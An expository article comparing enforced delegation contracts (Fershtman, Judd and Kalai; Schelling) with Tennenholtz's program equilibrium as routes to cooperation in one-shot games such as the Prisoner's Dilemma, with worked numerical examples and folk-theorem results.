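# Cooperation through enforced delegation contracts and through program equilibrium: a comparison

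## Cooperation in a game played once, and the two kinds of commitment

In game theory, a player makes a commitment by giving up some freedom of choice before play begins, in order to change what the other players will do. Commitments can sometimes help two players cooperate when they meet only once and each would gain by cheating the other. The standard model of this problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two ways to make such commitments are delegation contracts and program equilibrium. With delegation contracts, each player hires somebody else to play, under a pay rule that everyone can see and that a court or another enforcer upholds. With program equilibrium, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program before it picks a move.

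### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the puzzle to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who discussed it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker added the name and the prison sentences. In the story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting.

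With numbers in place of sentences, and Row's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better in both cases, which is what game theorists mean when they say that it strictly dominates cooperating. Row therefore doesn't need to predict Column's choice or even know Column's payoffs. The same holds for Column, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated. Talking beforehand doesn't help, because promising to cooperate doesn't change the payoffs.

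Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which each player's strategy is the best one available given what the other does. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the basic reason for taking equilibria seriously. If everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would prefer to do something else, and the prediction would fail. A prediction that both players cooperate fails because either can go from 3 to 5 by defecting. A prediction that only one player cooperates fails because that player can go from 0 to 1 by defecting.

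An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. Three of the four cells are Pareto optimal, including the two lopsided ones, since any move away from 5, 0 leaves the player who has the 5 with less. Mutual defection is not Pareto optimal, but it is the only equilibrium. With these payoffs, the same three cells remain Pareto optimal if lotteries are allowed. A coin toss between the two lopsided cells, for example, gives each player 2.5 on average, which is less than the 3 each gets from mutual cooperation.

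How badly one player can hurt the other also matters. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player, given that the player responds as well as possible. If Column cooperates with probability *q*, Row's best reply is to defect, which earns 5*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, on average. Column does the most damage by setting *q* to zero, so Row's minmax payoff is 1, and by symmetry so is Column's. The worst available punishment is therefore no worse than what the players already get when both defect. The economist Thomas Schelling drew a game of the same form in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) and remarked that neither player could threaten the other with anything worse than this outcome.

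A folk theorem is a result that every feasible outcome giving each player at least some floor, usually the minmax payoff, can be an equilibrium. The best-known folk theorems concern repeated play, where a player who cheats can lose the other's cooperation later. In the game above, the feasible outcomes are all the weighted averages of the four cells, and the floor is 1 for each player. The outcomes that meet this floor include 3, 3 and some very unequal divisions. For example, putting two-thirds of the weight on 5, 0 and one-third on 3, 3 gives Row about 4.33 and Column exactly 1. The outcome 5, 0 is excluded because Column can always do better than 0. Mutual defection meets the floor too, so a folk theorem shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium but doesn't rule out worse equilibria.

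Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved in *A commitment folk theorem* that, in any two-player game, players with a suitable set of commitment devices can reach the same range of payoffs in a single play as they could through repetition.

Usually one player commits first and the other responds, so analyzing commitments requires a stricter idea of equilibrium. Suppose Row moves first and Column sees the move before choosing. Column does better by defecting whatever Row has done (5 against 3, or 1 against 0). Row foresees this, expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and defects. This reasoning from the last move back to the first is called backward induction. It finds a subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including points the players never reach.

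The extra requirement of subgame perfection rules out bluffs. In an example from Schelling (1960), *The Strategy of Conflict*, one person threatens to blow both people up unless the other closes the window. If the other person closes it, nobody tests the threat, and the two strategies can be a Nash equilibrium. They are not subgame perfect, because if the window stayed open, the person making the threat would prefer to live than to carry it out. The threat is credible only if that person has arranged to have no choice about carrying it out.

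### Binding oneself through a delegate

Schelling's theory of commitment is about arranging to have no choice. His 1956 essay states the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled having the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, not the book itself.

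The essay's simplest example is the sale of a house. The buyer would pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to them, so the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer has gained by making some of their own options worse. For this to work, the seller must know about the bet and the buyer must have no way out of it. Schelling pointed out that the seller could get around the bet by finding the third party and offering a modest sum to cancel it.

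The essay describes two ways that sending a representative to bargain can have the same effect. The representative may carry instructions that are difficult or impossible to change, as when a board of directors authorises a purchase at $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. Or the representative may have different interests from the sender. For example, an insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more credibly than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

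Schelling, like most economists, called the hired party an "agent". That word now also covers AI agents and actors of every kind, so "delegate" is a clearer name for the person or system hired to choose the action. The "principal" is the player who hires the delegate, and the "base game" is the original game, whose payoffs the principals care about.

The 1960 book works through a case in which the delegate's interests do all the binding. The base game here is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. Column moves first, choosing left or right, and Row's side answers with top or bottom:

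| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row's side plays top | Row 5, Column 3, delegate 2 | Row 0, Column 2, delegate 1 |
| Row's side plays bottom | Row 0, Column 4, delegate 1 | Row 1, Column 5, delegate 0 |

If Row answers in person, Row will play top against left and bottom against right. Column expects this and plays right, so Column gets 5 and Row gets 1. If Row instead irreversibly hands the decision to the delegate, the delegate will play top either way, because it prefers top in both columns (2 over 1, and 1 over 0). Column can then get 3 from left or 2 from right, so Column plays left and Row gets 5. As Schelling noted, Row benefits even if the delegate's 2 comes out of Row's payoff, since Row keeps 3, compared with 1 without a delegate.

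### Why the promise has to be conditional

The delegate in that example plays top whatever Column does. This is an unconditional commitment, which fixes an action in advance, and it is useless in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Row sends a delegate with public and irrevocable instructions to cooperate. Column would get 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so Column defects. Row gets 0, instead of the 1 Row would have had without any commitment. Instructions to defect change nothing, since Column defects in reply and both get 1 as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise notes that computer programs that always cooperate earn the lowest payoff against any program that recognises and exploits them.

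Row needs a promise that holds only if Column cooperates too. Schelling's book distinguishes an ordinary commitment, which fixes a course of action, from a threat, which fixes a course of reaction. A promise can also fix a reaction. When the players move in turn, one such promise is enough. If Column moves second and can make a binding promise to copy Row's move, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and so cooperates. Column then gets 3, up from 1. Once Row has cooperated, though, Column would prefer to defect and get 5, so the promise must still bind Column at that point. It would not be enough for Row to read Column's intentions, because a player can drop an intention when doing so brings a higher payoff.

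When the players move at the same time, a single promise is no longer enough, and Schelling concluded that both players must be able to make enforceable ones. It is less obvious what these promises should refer to, because neither player can copy a move that the other has not yet made. Suppose both commit to matching the other's action. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy these commitments, and nothing determines which will occur. If Row commits to matching and Column commits to doing the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments. Kalai and colleagues give a commercial example in which two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, so no two prices can make both advertisements true.

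Their solution is to let each commitment respond to the other player's commitment rather than to the action it produces. They illustrate this with a divorce in which the couple face the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, a flexible lawyer, or no lawyer. Tough lawyers always fight. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and fight everyone else, and the lawyers know each other's types. With the numbers above, if both spouses hire flexible lawyers, each gets 3. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer, or who fights without a lawyer, gets 1. A spouse who cooperates without a lawyer gets 0, because the other side's flexible lawyer still fights. Neither spouse gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the couple divorce only once.

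The example assumes that flexible lawyers behave as described even when fighting would be better for their client, and that the other side can tell them from tough ones. Delegation contracts and program equilibrium each provide a mechanism to support these assumptions.

### The two arrangements

Enforced delegation works through the delegate's pay. Each principal signs an incentive contract with a delegate, and all the players see the contracts before anyone plays the base game. The delegates then choose whatever earns them the most under their contracts, which a court or other enforcer upholds. The central result, from *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991), applies when the contracts are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. Every Pareto optimal outcome of the base game can then become the unique subgame perfect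 equilibrium of the larger game, in which the principals first choose contracts and the delegates then play. Kalai and colleagues later described the result as a partial folk theorem for a special class of games.

In a program game, each player writes a program instead of hiring someone for wages, and both players submit their programs at the same time. Each program receives the other's text as input and returns an action for the base game, and the players get the payoffs that those actions produce. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own program. The condition for cooperating is written into the code, so a program can cooperate with some opponents and defect against others, depending on their text.

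Delegation contracts and program equilibrium differ in four ways that bear on the choice between them. First, a contract is binding because a court can punish a breach, while a program is binding because a machine runs the code as submitted. Second, a contract's pay rule can respond only to what the enforcer can check, while a program can respond to another program's text. Third, they cope differently when two players write the same commitment in different words. Finally, they differ in how well they suit agents that can inspect one another before acting.

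## How publicly observed incentive contracts produce cooperation

An observable incentive contract sets what the delegate will earn from each possible result of the base game. It does not specify an action, so the delegate chooses one after seeing the other side's contract. Fershtman and colleagues analysed this arrangement as a two-stage delegation game, with one stage for choosing contracts and one for playing the base game.

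### The delegation game, step by step

Polo and Tedeschi, in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, break the two stages into smaller steps, for two principals with one delegate each. Each principal offers their delegate a contract, and the delegate accepts if it promises at least as much as the delegate could get elsewhere. If a delegate refuses, the game ends. Once both accept, the contracts become public. Each delegate then chooses an action, knowing both contracts. Finally, the actions become known and verifiable in court, and each principal pays what the contract requires.

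In that model, pay can depend directly on the actions of both sides. Fershtman and colleagues used a narrower kind of contract, which Merzoni (2008), in *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, describes as a target scheme. The delegate's pay depends on what the principal earns, and it stops rising at the amount the principal earns when the joint payoff is highest. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, that amount is 3.

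Such a contract doesn't mention the other side, but a principal's earnings depend on both sides' actions. Row earns 3 only when both cooperate and 1 only when both defect, so a wage tied to Row's earnings depends indirectly on what Column's delegate does. Pay tied only to results can therefore produce conditional behaviour.

The effect is easiest to see when the players move in turn. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives a bargaining example in which one player makes a low or a high offer and the other accepts or rejects it. Accepting a low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, accepting a high offer reverses the amounts, and rejecting either offer leaves both with nothing. A responder who plays in person will take $1 over nothing, so the proposer makes the low offer.

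Now the responder hires a delegate, whose contract pays a fixed wage for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one, and nothing otherwise. The delegate will reject a low offer, so the proposer, who has seen the contract, makes the high one. The responder gets $5 minus the wage and the cost of hiring, which is an improvement if those total less than $4.

### A pay rule for the Prisoner's Dilemma

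When both sides move at once, a delegate has no offer to react to and has to predict the other delegate's action from that delegate's contract. The following pay rule is an invented illustration, not the one Fershtman and colleagues used. A delegate gets 2 cents if the principal earns $3, 1 cent if the principal earns $1, and nothing otherwise. These wages are small enough to ignore when calculating the principals' earnings.

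If both principals use this rule, the delegates play the following game, with the wage of Row's delegate first:

| | Column's delegate cooperates | Column's delegate defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row's delegate cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row's delegate defects | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A delegate who expects the other delegate to cooperate gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, and so cooperates. If the delegate expects defection instead, cooperating yields 0 and defecting yields 1, so the delegate defects. The base game's temptation to defect against a cooperator is gone, because the contract pays the delegate nothing when the principal earns 5. If both delegates cooperate, each principal earns 3.

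Suppose Column's principal tries to take advantage of this by hiring a profit-maximizer, a delegate whose wage is a fixed share of Column's earnings. This delegate does better by defecting whatever Row's side does. Row's delegate can see that from the contract, expects defection, and defects too. Column's principal ends up with 1 instead of 3. The wages here produce the behaviour that Kalai and colleagues assumed for the flexible lawyers in their divorce example.

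Cooperation also depends on the contracts being public. If they were secret, Column's principal could hire the profit-maximizer without Row's delegate noticing, and earn 5 while Row's delegate went on cooperating. Row's principal could do the same, so neither side would have reason to expect cooperation. Koçkesen and Ok cite a general result, which Michael Katz proved in 1991, that a game with unobservable contracts has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with delegates as without them. They also find that hidden contracts can still matter if the players move in turn and the other side can see that somebody has hired a delegate. That doesn't help in a Prisoner's Dilemma with simultaneous moves, where the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. Merzoni adds that the players must not only see the contracts but also be sure that nobody has secretly renegotiated them.

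### What the theorem claims

Fershtman and colleagues prove more generally that when contracts are common knowledge, any Pareto optimal outcome, not just mutual cooperation, can become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium.

The words "can become" need explaining, because one game cannot have several unique equilibria. Shino (2012), in *2x2 Delegation Games With Implementability In Weakly Undominated SPNE*, argues that the model, which had circulated in a 1987 version, should be read as a problem in mechanism design. Mechanism design is the part of economics that looks for rules that lead self-interested players to a chosen outcome. On that reading, the theorem shows that suitable pay rules exist for each outcome, but it doesn't predict which outcome the principals will pick.

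It also cannot cover 5, 0 if principals can hire anyone. That outcome is Pareto optimal, but Column's principal could always hire a profit-maximizer and earn at least 1.

Polo and Tedeschi point to two limits of this partial folk theorem. It assumes separable utility, meaning roughly that the value a player puts on money doesn't depend on the actions taken in the game. It also covers only Pareto efficient outcomes, while a full folk theorem would include inefficient ones that still give each player the minimum. They prove a version without either restriction, in which every individually rational outcome can be an equilibrium. An outcome is individually rational here if each principal gets at least their minmax payoff and at least what they could get by staying out, and if each delegate is willing to take the job. But their theorem does not establish uniqueness.

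Uniqueness is harder to achieve. Economists say that a set of rules fully implements an outcome if every equilibrium under those rules leads to it. Shino says that Fershtman and colleagues achieve this with a special assumption, "implementability with mutually rational agents". Shino considers this non-standard because it strengthens the meaning of implementation instead of using a stricter definition of equilibrium, as is usual.

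The invented pay rule shows why some extra assumption is necessary. If both delegates work under it and each expects the other to defect, both defect. Each then gets 1 and would get 0 by switching alone, so mutual defection is also an equilibrium. The principals earn 1 each, as they would have without delegates, even though they signed the contracts that were supposed to bring cooperation. Two sensible delegates will probably choose the cooperative equilibrium, which pays each of them twice as much, but a court that enforces the contracts cannot make them do so.

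### When a delegate randomizes

A more serious problem with the example is that a principal can exploit it. Suppose Row's delegate works under the invented rule, while Column's principal hires a delegate at a flat wage, who therefore has no reason to prefer either action. Suppose also that everybody expects Column's delegate to cooperate 40% of the time.

Row's delegate then expects 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 from cooperating and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from defecting, so it cooperates. Column's principal earns 3 in 40% of cases and 5 in the other 60%, an average of 4.2. Although Row's delegate followed its incentives, Row's principal does much worse, earning 3 in 40% of cases and nothing in the rest, an average of 1.2.

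A defender of the pay rule could answer that hiring a delegate on flat pay is a gamble, because the delegate might defect every time. Row's delegate would then defect too, and Column would earn 1. But Column's principal can get a similar result without that risk by paying the delegate 1 if Column earns 5, 9 if Column earns 0, and nothing otherwise. This delegate wants to do the opposite of what Row's delegate does, while Row's delegate wants to do the same as Column's. No pair of definite actions can satisfy both, so in the only equilibrium both randomize. Row's delegate cooperates 90% of the time and Column's delegate one-third of the time. At those rates, Column's delegate expects 0.9 from either action and Row's delegate expects two-thirds, so both are indifferent. Column's principal earns about 3.97 on average, still well above 3. The example therefore works only if the delegates do not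 randomize.

Raising the reward for mutual cooperation gives the rival more room to cheat, because the delegate becomes willing to cooperate with a rival who is less likely to do so. Lowering the reward means the rival has to cooperate more reliably, but some room for cheating always remains if the delegate strictly prefers to cooperate with a rival who is certain to cooperate. If the reward is not too small, such a delegate will also cooperate with a rival who does so 99 times in 100, and that rival's principal earns 3.02.

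A target contract does prevent Column's principal from gaining through a clever contract. Suppose the delegate's wage equals the principal's earnings but is capped at 3. Against a rival who is certain to cooperate, the delegate gets 3 from either action. Against one who is certain to defect, the delegate gets 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Defecting therefore pays more whenever there is any chance that the rival will defect. So a rival who randomizes meets defection and earns at most 1, and a rival who always cooperates earns at most 3.

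But Row's delegate now has no positive reason to cooperate. Cooperating is as good as defecting in the best case and worse in every other, so defecting weakly dominates it. A slight doubt about the rival is enough to make the delegate defect.

Shino raises this objection against the original model in *Bertrand Delegation Games With Implementability In Weakly Undominated SPNE* (2012), a paper on firms that compete on price. Shino finds it hard to justify, under the assumption of mutual rationality, that players choose weakly dominated strategies when each has a weakly dominant one. The paper on two-by-two games models the delegates' decision whether to take the job and excludes equilibria that use weakly dominated strategies. Every efficient outcome is then fully implementable in certain two-by-two games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. So the uniqueness claim can survive in a more standard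 form, at least in small games.

A delegate's incentives are hard to rely on because a contract fixes what the delegate wants, but the delegate's choice of action still depends on what they expect the other side to do. Row's delegate predicts this from the other delegate's contract, without checking whether Column's side has committed to cooperating. Some contracts, such as flat pay, give very little basis for a prediction. Row's principal needs the delegate to predict correctly, and also to break ties in the right direction when the wages leave the delegate indifferent.

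### The Cournot duopoly

Fershtman and colleagues demonstrate their theorem with a Cournot-type duopoly, a market in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The owners are the principals and the managers are the delegates. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that the price is 90 minus total output and that each unit costs 30 to make. Before wages, the possibilities then include these:

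| | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each owner chooses output alone | 20 | 50 | 400 |
| The owners maximize joint profit | 15 | 60 | 450 |
| Both managers have linear contracts | 24 | 42 | 288 |

The owners would like to produce 15 each, but an owner who expects the other to produce 15 can earn more, about 506, by producing 22.5. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both owners profit from cooperating, but each can profit more by cheating while the other cooperates. Cooperation here means collusion at the buyers' expense.

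Under a target contract, the manager's wage rises with the firm's profit until profit reaches 450, then stays flat. If the rival produces 15, the manager gets the full wage by producing 15 and would get no more by producing 22.5. The rival owner cannot earn more than 450 by choosing a different contract, provided the managers choose definite outputs. The two firms together can earn at most 900, so the rival earns at most 450 if the first manager reaches 450. If the first manager cannot reach 450, the wage still rises with profit, so the manager maximizes profit. Against that response, the rival can earn at most 450, which it does by producing 30.

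The weaknesses also carry over. Two managers with target contracts could both produce 20, missing the target, and neither could do better by changing only their own output. And if the rival produces 15, the manager gets the same wage for any output from 15 to 30. For this reason, Merzoni argues that the theorem would not hold under moral hazard, where a delegate has private costs or preferences and the principal cannot fully observe the delegate's actions. With these numbers, a manager who dislikes work would choose 15, which happens to be what the owners want. A manager who enjoys running a large factory would choose 30 and cut the rival's profit to 225. Katz (2006), in *Observable Contracts as Commitments*, obtained a folk theorem that does cover hidden actions by letting the contracts depend on one another.

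The last row of the table shows that public, binding contracts can also make both principals worse off. Two earlier models, Fershtman and Judd (1987) and Sklivas (1987), require the manager's pay to be linear in the firm's revenue and costs. Under such a contract, an owner wants an aggressive manager, because a rival who expects high output will produce less. With the numbers above, each owner would have the manager count only 60% of production costs. This benefits an owner who is the only one to delegate, but when both delegate, output rises and profits fall below what the owners would have earned by running the firms themselves.

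Polo and Tedeschi explain why the linear contracts lead to a single, bad equilibrium while richer contracts allow a great many. In a delegation game, each principal in effect picks the best available point on the other delegate's reaction function, which gives that delegate's best action for each action of the rival. A linear contract can raise or lower a manager's output, but the manager still cuts output by half a unit for each extra unit the rival makes. If pay can also depend on the rival's profit, an owner can change that response too. Polo and Tedeschi found that any individually rational outcome then becomes possible.

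For example, suppose a manager's pay is the firm's revenue, minus three times its costs, minus three times the rival's profit, plus a fixed sum large enough to make the job worth taking. This pay is always highest when the manager produces exactly as much as the rival. An owner who faces such a manager knows that the manager will match any extra unit, so the owner wants to produce 15, which gives each firm a profit of 450.

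If both owners use this contract, however, each manager wants to match the other, and any pair of equal outputs is an equilibrium between them. They might each produce 15, but they might also each produce 20 or nothing. The same indeterminacy arises when two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma both commit to matching the other's action.

*Regular Equilibria and Negative Welfare Implications in Delegation Games* (Tajika, 2019) shows that the problem goes beyond this one contract. Tajika studies games in which players commit to reaction functions and looks for regular equilibria, where the reaction functions have an invertible Jacobian. This condition excludes reaction functions that touch or overlap as the two matching rules do. In two-player games where the players' preferences are misaligned, every efficient outcome fails a condition that regular equilibria must meet, so reaction functions can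 support efficient cooperation only at the more fragile, non-regular equilibria.

A principal might prefer an arrangement that doesn't require forecasting how the delegates will play. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* considers principals who change their delegates' objectives so that every principal is guaranteed at least as much as under the default instructions. The paper gives examples where this is possible without assigning probabilities to the delegates' behaviour. Because the guarantee is relative to the default, it does not ensure full cooperation. Such improvements can also be difficult to find. Under some specific assumptions about how the delegates play, the search is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases.

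## How programs that read each other produce cooperation

A delegate has to predict the other side's action from a contract, and a clever rival can exploit that prediction. A program game requires less prediction because each program receives the other side's commitment as text and can respond to the text itself.

Tennenholtz named the arrangement in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Software that acts for people online, such as the eBay proxies that bid for users, motivated the work. In the paper's example, two programmers share a computer, and each must decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Each would rather have both spaces open than both closed, but does best by using the other's space and keeping their own closed. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each programmer leaves the decision to a program.

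### The program game

The base game can be any game with finitely many actions. Each player *i* submits a program *pᵢ* from a permitted set without knowing the others' programs. Each program then receives the text of all the submitted programs and returns a probability for each of its player's actions. A machine draws each player's action with those probabilities, and the players get the payoffs of the base game. Player *i*'s expected payoff is *Uᵢ*(*p₁*, …, *pₙ*).

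The programs (*p₁*, …, *pₙ*) are a program equilibrium if no player *i* can raise *Uᵢ* by switching to another program *pᵢ′* while everyone else's program stays the same. A program equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs.

The set of permitted programs matters because a program that runs forever never returns an action. Tennenholtz avoids this with a small language that can store values, compare two items, branch on the result and act. It has no loops, so every program stops. Anyone who submits a faulty program gets a payoff worse than any in the base game. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, allow a wider range of programs. They leave the payoffs undefined if the programs fail to halt, and when they check for an equilibrium, they consider only deviations after which every program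 still halts.

The program game differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma because programs can read each other. If the only permitted programs were "cooperate" and "defect", the two games would be the same. Tennenholtz takes this idea from John von Neumann's 1945 draft report on the EDVAC, an early computer. A program is a set of instructions, but it is also a file that it or another program can read and compare with other files. Von Neumann wrote the report around the time *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* appeared, but Tennenholtz points out that the equilibrium analysis connecting the two ideas came only in the 1950s.

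### The exact-copy program

Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma uses both roles:

```
IF the other program's text is identical to mine
THEN cooperate
ELSE defect
```

The exact-copy program, which Cooper and colleagues call CliqueBot, compares the two programs as files. The machine then carries out the result as an instruction.

Suppose Column submits it. With the payoffs used earlier, Row's options include these:

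| Row submits | Column's program | Row's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The exact-copy program | cooperates | 3 |
| "Always defect" | defects | 1 |
| "Always cooperate" | defects | 0 |
| "Cooperate 40% of the time" | defects | 0.6 |

Column's program defects against any program whose text isn't an exact copy of its own. Row then gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so each of the infinitely many possible deviations earns Row at most 1, compared with 3 for the copy. The same is true for Column, so two exact-copy programs are a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate.

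In the last row of the table, the rival cooperates 40% of the time. A delegate under the invented pay rule would cooperate with this rival, but an exact-copy program defects because the rival's program randomizes and therefore has a different text.

Comparing the two programs' texts always gives a definite answer, unlike two promises to match each other's action, because both texts exist before either program runs. Tennenholtz presents this comparison as a way to give "I will cooperate if you will cooperate" a rigorous meaning.

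Comparing only part of the text would not be safe. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, told Filan about a tournament around 2014 in which many entries looked for particular words in the opponent's code. As Oesterheld remembers it, the winning program contained such words and defected anyway. Comparing the whole text prevents this trick, because a program that copies all of an exact-copy program also copies its behavior and so cooperates.

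### How a program can refer to its own text

In Tennenholtz's language, a program can refer to itself with the keyword MY PROGRAM. Without that keyword, the exact-copy program looks impossible to write. It seems to need a complete copy of its own text to compare with the opponent's, but a text that contained all of itself and anything else would be longer than itself.

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, solved the problem by having the program store only half of its own text. The first half of the text is a set of instructions, and the second half is the same instructions in quotation marks. The program checks that the other program begins with the quoted passage and that the rest of it is the same passage in quotation marks. Only an identical text passes both checks. The program doesn't need to store a copy of its second half because it can produce one by putting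 quotation marks around the stored passage.

Howard also wrote this out as a 37-line program in BASIC. Eighteen lines are instructions, another 18 store those instructions as data, and the last line marks the end. The economist Nakayama later used a recursion theorem, a general result about programs that refer to themselves, to show that a program can recognise similar programs as well as exact copies.

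### The folk theorem for programs

The same construction works in other games if the program specifies what to do in place of "cooperate" and "defect". The players first need an agreed strategy for each of them, which may involve randomizing. They also need a punishment for each player *i*, meaning strategies by which the others hold *i* to the minmax payoff. Every player then submits this program:

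```
IF some other player i has submitted a different text
THEN play my part in punishing player i
ELSE play my part of the agreed strategies
```

The players' programs must have identical text, even though the players may have different roles. Tennenholtz therefore writes every player's role into each copy, and the program uses a second keyword, MY INDEX, to identify the player it is acting for. If several players deviate, the program punishes the deviator with the lowest index. This choice doesn't affect the equilibrium, which only has to withstand a deviation by one player.

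If everyone submits the program, everyone gets the agreed payoff. If player *i* alone submits something else, the others punish, and *i* gets at most the minmax payoff. So no player gains by deviating if the agreed payoff is at least that high. Tennenholtz concludes that the payoffs possible in program equilibrium are exactly the feasible ones that give each player at least their minmax payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every equilibrium gives each player at least the minmax payoff of 1, because a player who submits "always defect" gets at least 1 against any program.

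A three-player game from Cooper and colleagues illustrates how the punishments work. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives each of the three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can do nothing or transfer 3 from one of those two players to the other. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6.

Suppose that player 2 submits a program that defects. Player 2 would get 11 if nobody responded. If only player 1 punished, by taking 3 away, player 2 would get 8 and would still gain by deviating. Under Tennenholtz's program, player 3 also defects, which leaves player 2 with 5. That is less than the 6 from cooperating, so player 2 has no reason to deviate. Players 1 and 3 can tell whom to punish by comparing the texts, because only player 2's differs.

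The theorem also covers very unequal outcomes, such as one in the Prisoner's Dilemma that gives Row about 4.33 and Column exactly 1. In this outcome, Column's program always cooperates and Row's cooperates only a third of the time. Tennenholtz notes that real computers can represent probabilities only to limited precision. If Row's program rounded one-third down, Column would get slightly less than 1 and would do better to submit "always defect".

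As with other folk theorems, bad outcomes can also be equilibria, including the one in which both players submit "always defect", so the players still have to settle on an equilibrium. But once both have submitted exact-copy programs, the programs are certain to cooperate, unlike two delegates under the invented pay rule.

### What independent randomizing leaves out

Each program in Tennenholtz's model draws its own random numbers, so the players cannot coordinate their random choices. Cooper and colleagues therefore state the theorem for payoffs that are feasible "without correlation".

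The restriction costs nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, where independent randomizing can produce every weighted average of the four cells. It matters in a game that Kalai and colleagues call fight-or-relinquish:

| | Column fights | Column relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| Row fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Row relinquishes | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The minmax payoff is 2, since a player who fights gets at least that. The players could get 5 each on average by tossing one coin to decide who fights and who relinquishes. Two programs with separate coins cannot do this, because sometimes both will fight and sometimes both will relinquish.

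Suppose each program fights with probability *p*. Each player then gets 2*p*² + 10*p*(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 8*p*². The maximum is 3.125, when *p* is 5/8. At that point the programs make the same choice, and so waste the opportunity, 53% of the time. Unequal probabilities don't help both players, because the player whose program fights less often always gets less than 3.125.

No program equilibrium of this game is Pareto optimal once joint lotteries are possible. Without a shared coin, the programs can avoid the two wasteful cells only if one player always fights and the other always relinquishes. The player who relinquishes then gets 0 and would do better to submit "always fight". This is why Kalai and colleagues say that Tennenholtz's equilibria fall short of efficiency. Tennenholtz acknowledged this in a footnote and left mixtures of programs for later work.

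### Earlier versions of the idea

Oesterheld told Filan that the setting dates from about 1984 and that researchers have reinvented it perhaps three times since. The early papers all arrived at the exact-copy program.

The economist Preston McAfee wrote the 1984 paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*, but never published it in a journal. Howard reached the same result independently and learned of McAfee's work only shortly before the 1988 article went to press.

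In 1966, Anatol Rapoport argued that two perfectly rational players in identical positions must reach the same decision, so each should cooperate, because the other will then do the same. Howard found this argument strange and tried to make sense of it by replacing the rational players with computer programs. Following a suggestion by the game theorist Ken Binmore, he assumed that the players know each other's algorithms instead of assuming that they know each other to be rational.

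In Howard's imaginary Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, each program plays every other program once, cannot tell individuals apart, and receives its opponent's code. In the real tournaments that Robert Axelrod had already run, programs played about 200 times against each opponent and could remember earlier moves.

Howard first considered a program that simulates its opponent and then picks the best reply. Two such programs would simulate each other forever. Simulating the opponent also seemed pointless, since defecting is the best reply to either action. Howard then showed that MIRROR, the exact-copy program, can outscore constant defection. In Howard's version, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. With five copies of MIRROR and five constant defectors, each defector gets 1 from each of nine opponents, or 9 in total. Each MIRROR gets 2 from each of the four other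 copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, or 13 in total.

The programs need only compare the parts that they use for this game, and can differ in everything else. Howard made this point in reply to the objection that two players with the same program are really a single player, and so are not playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two different programs, P and Q, can also be a program equilibrium if each cooperates only with the exact text of the other, and so defects against a copy of itself. Replacing either program with any other text would then make the other defect. The players can therefore differ, but each must know in advance exactly which text to expect from the other.

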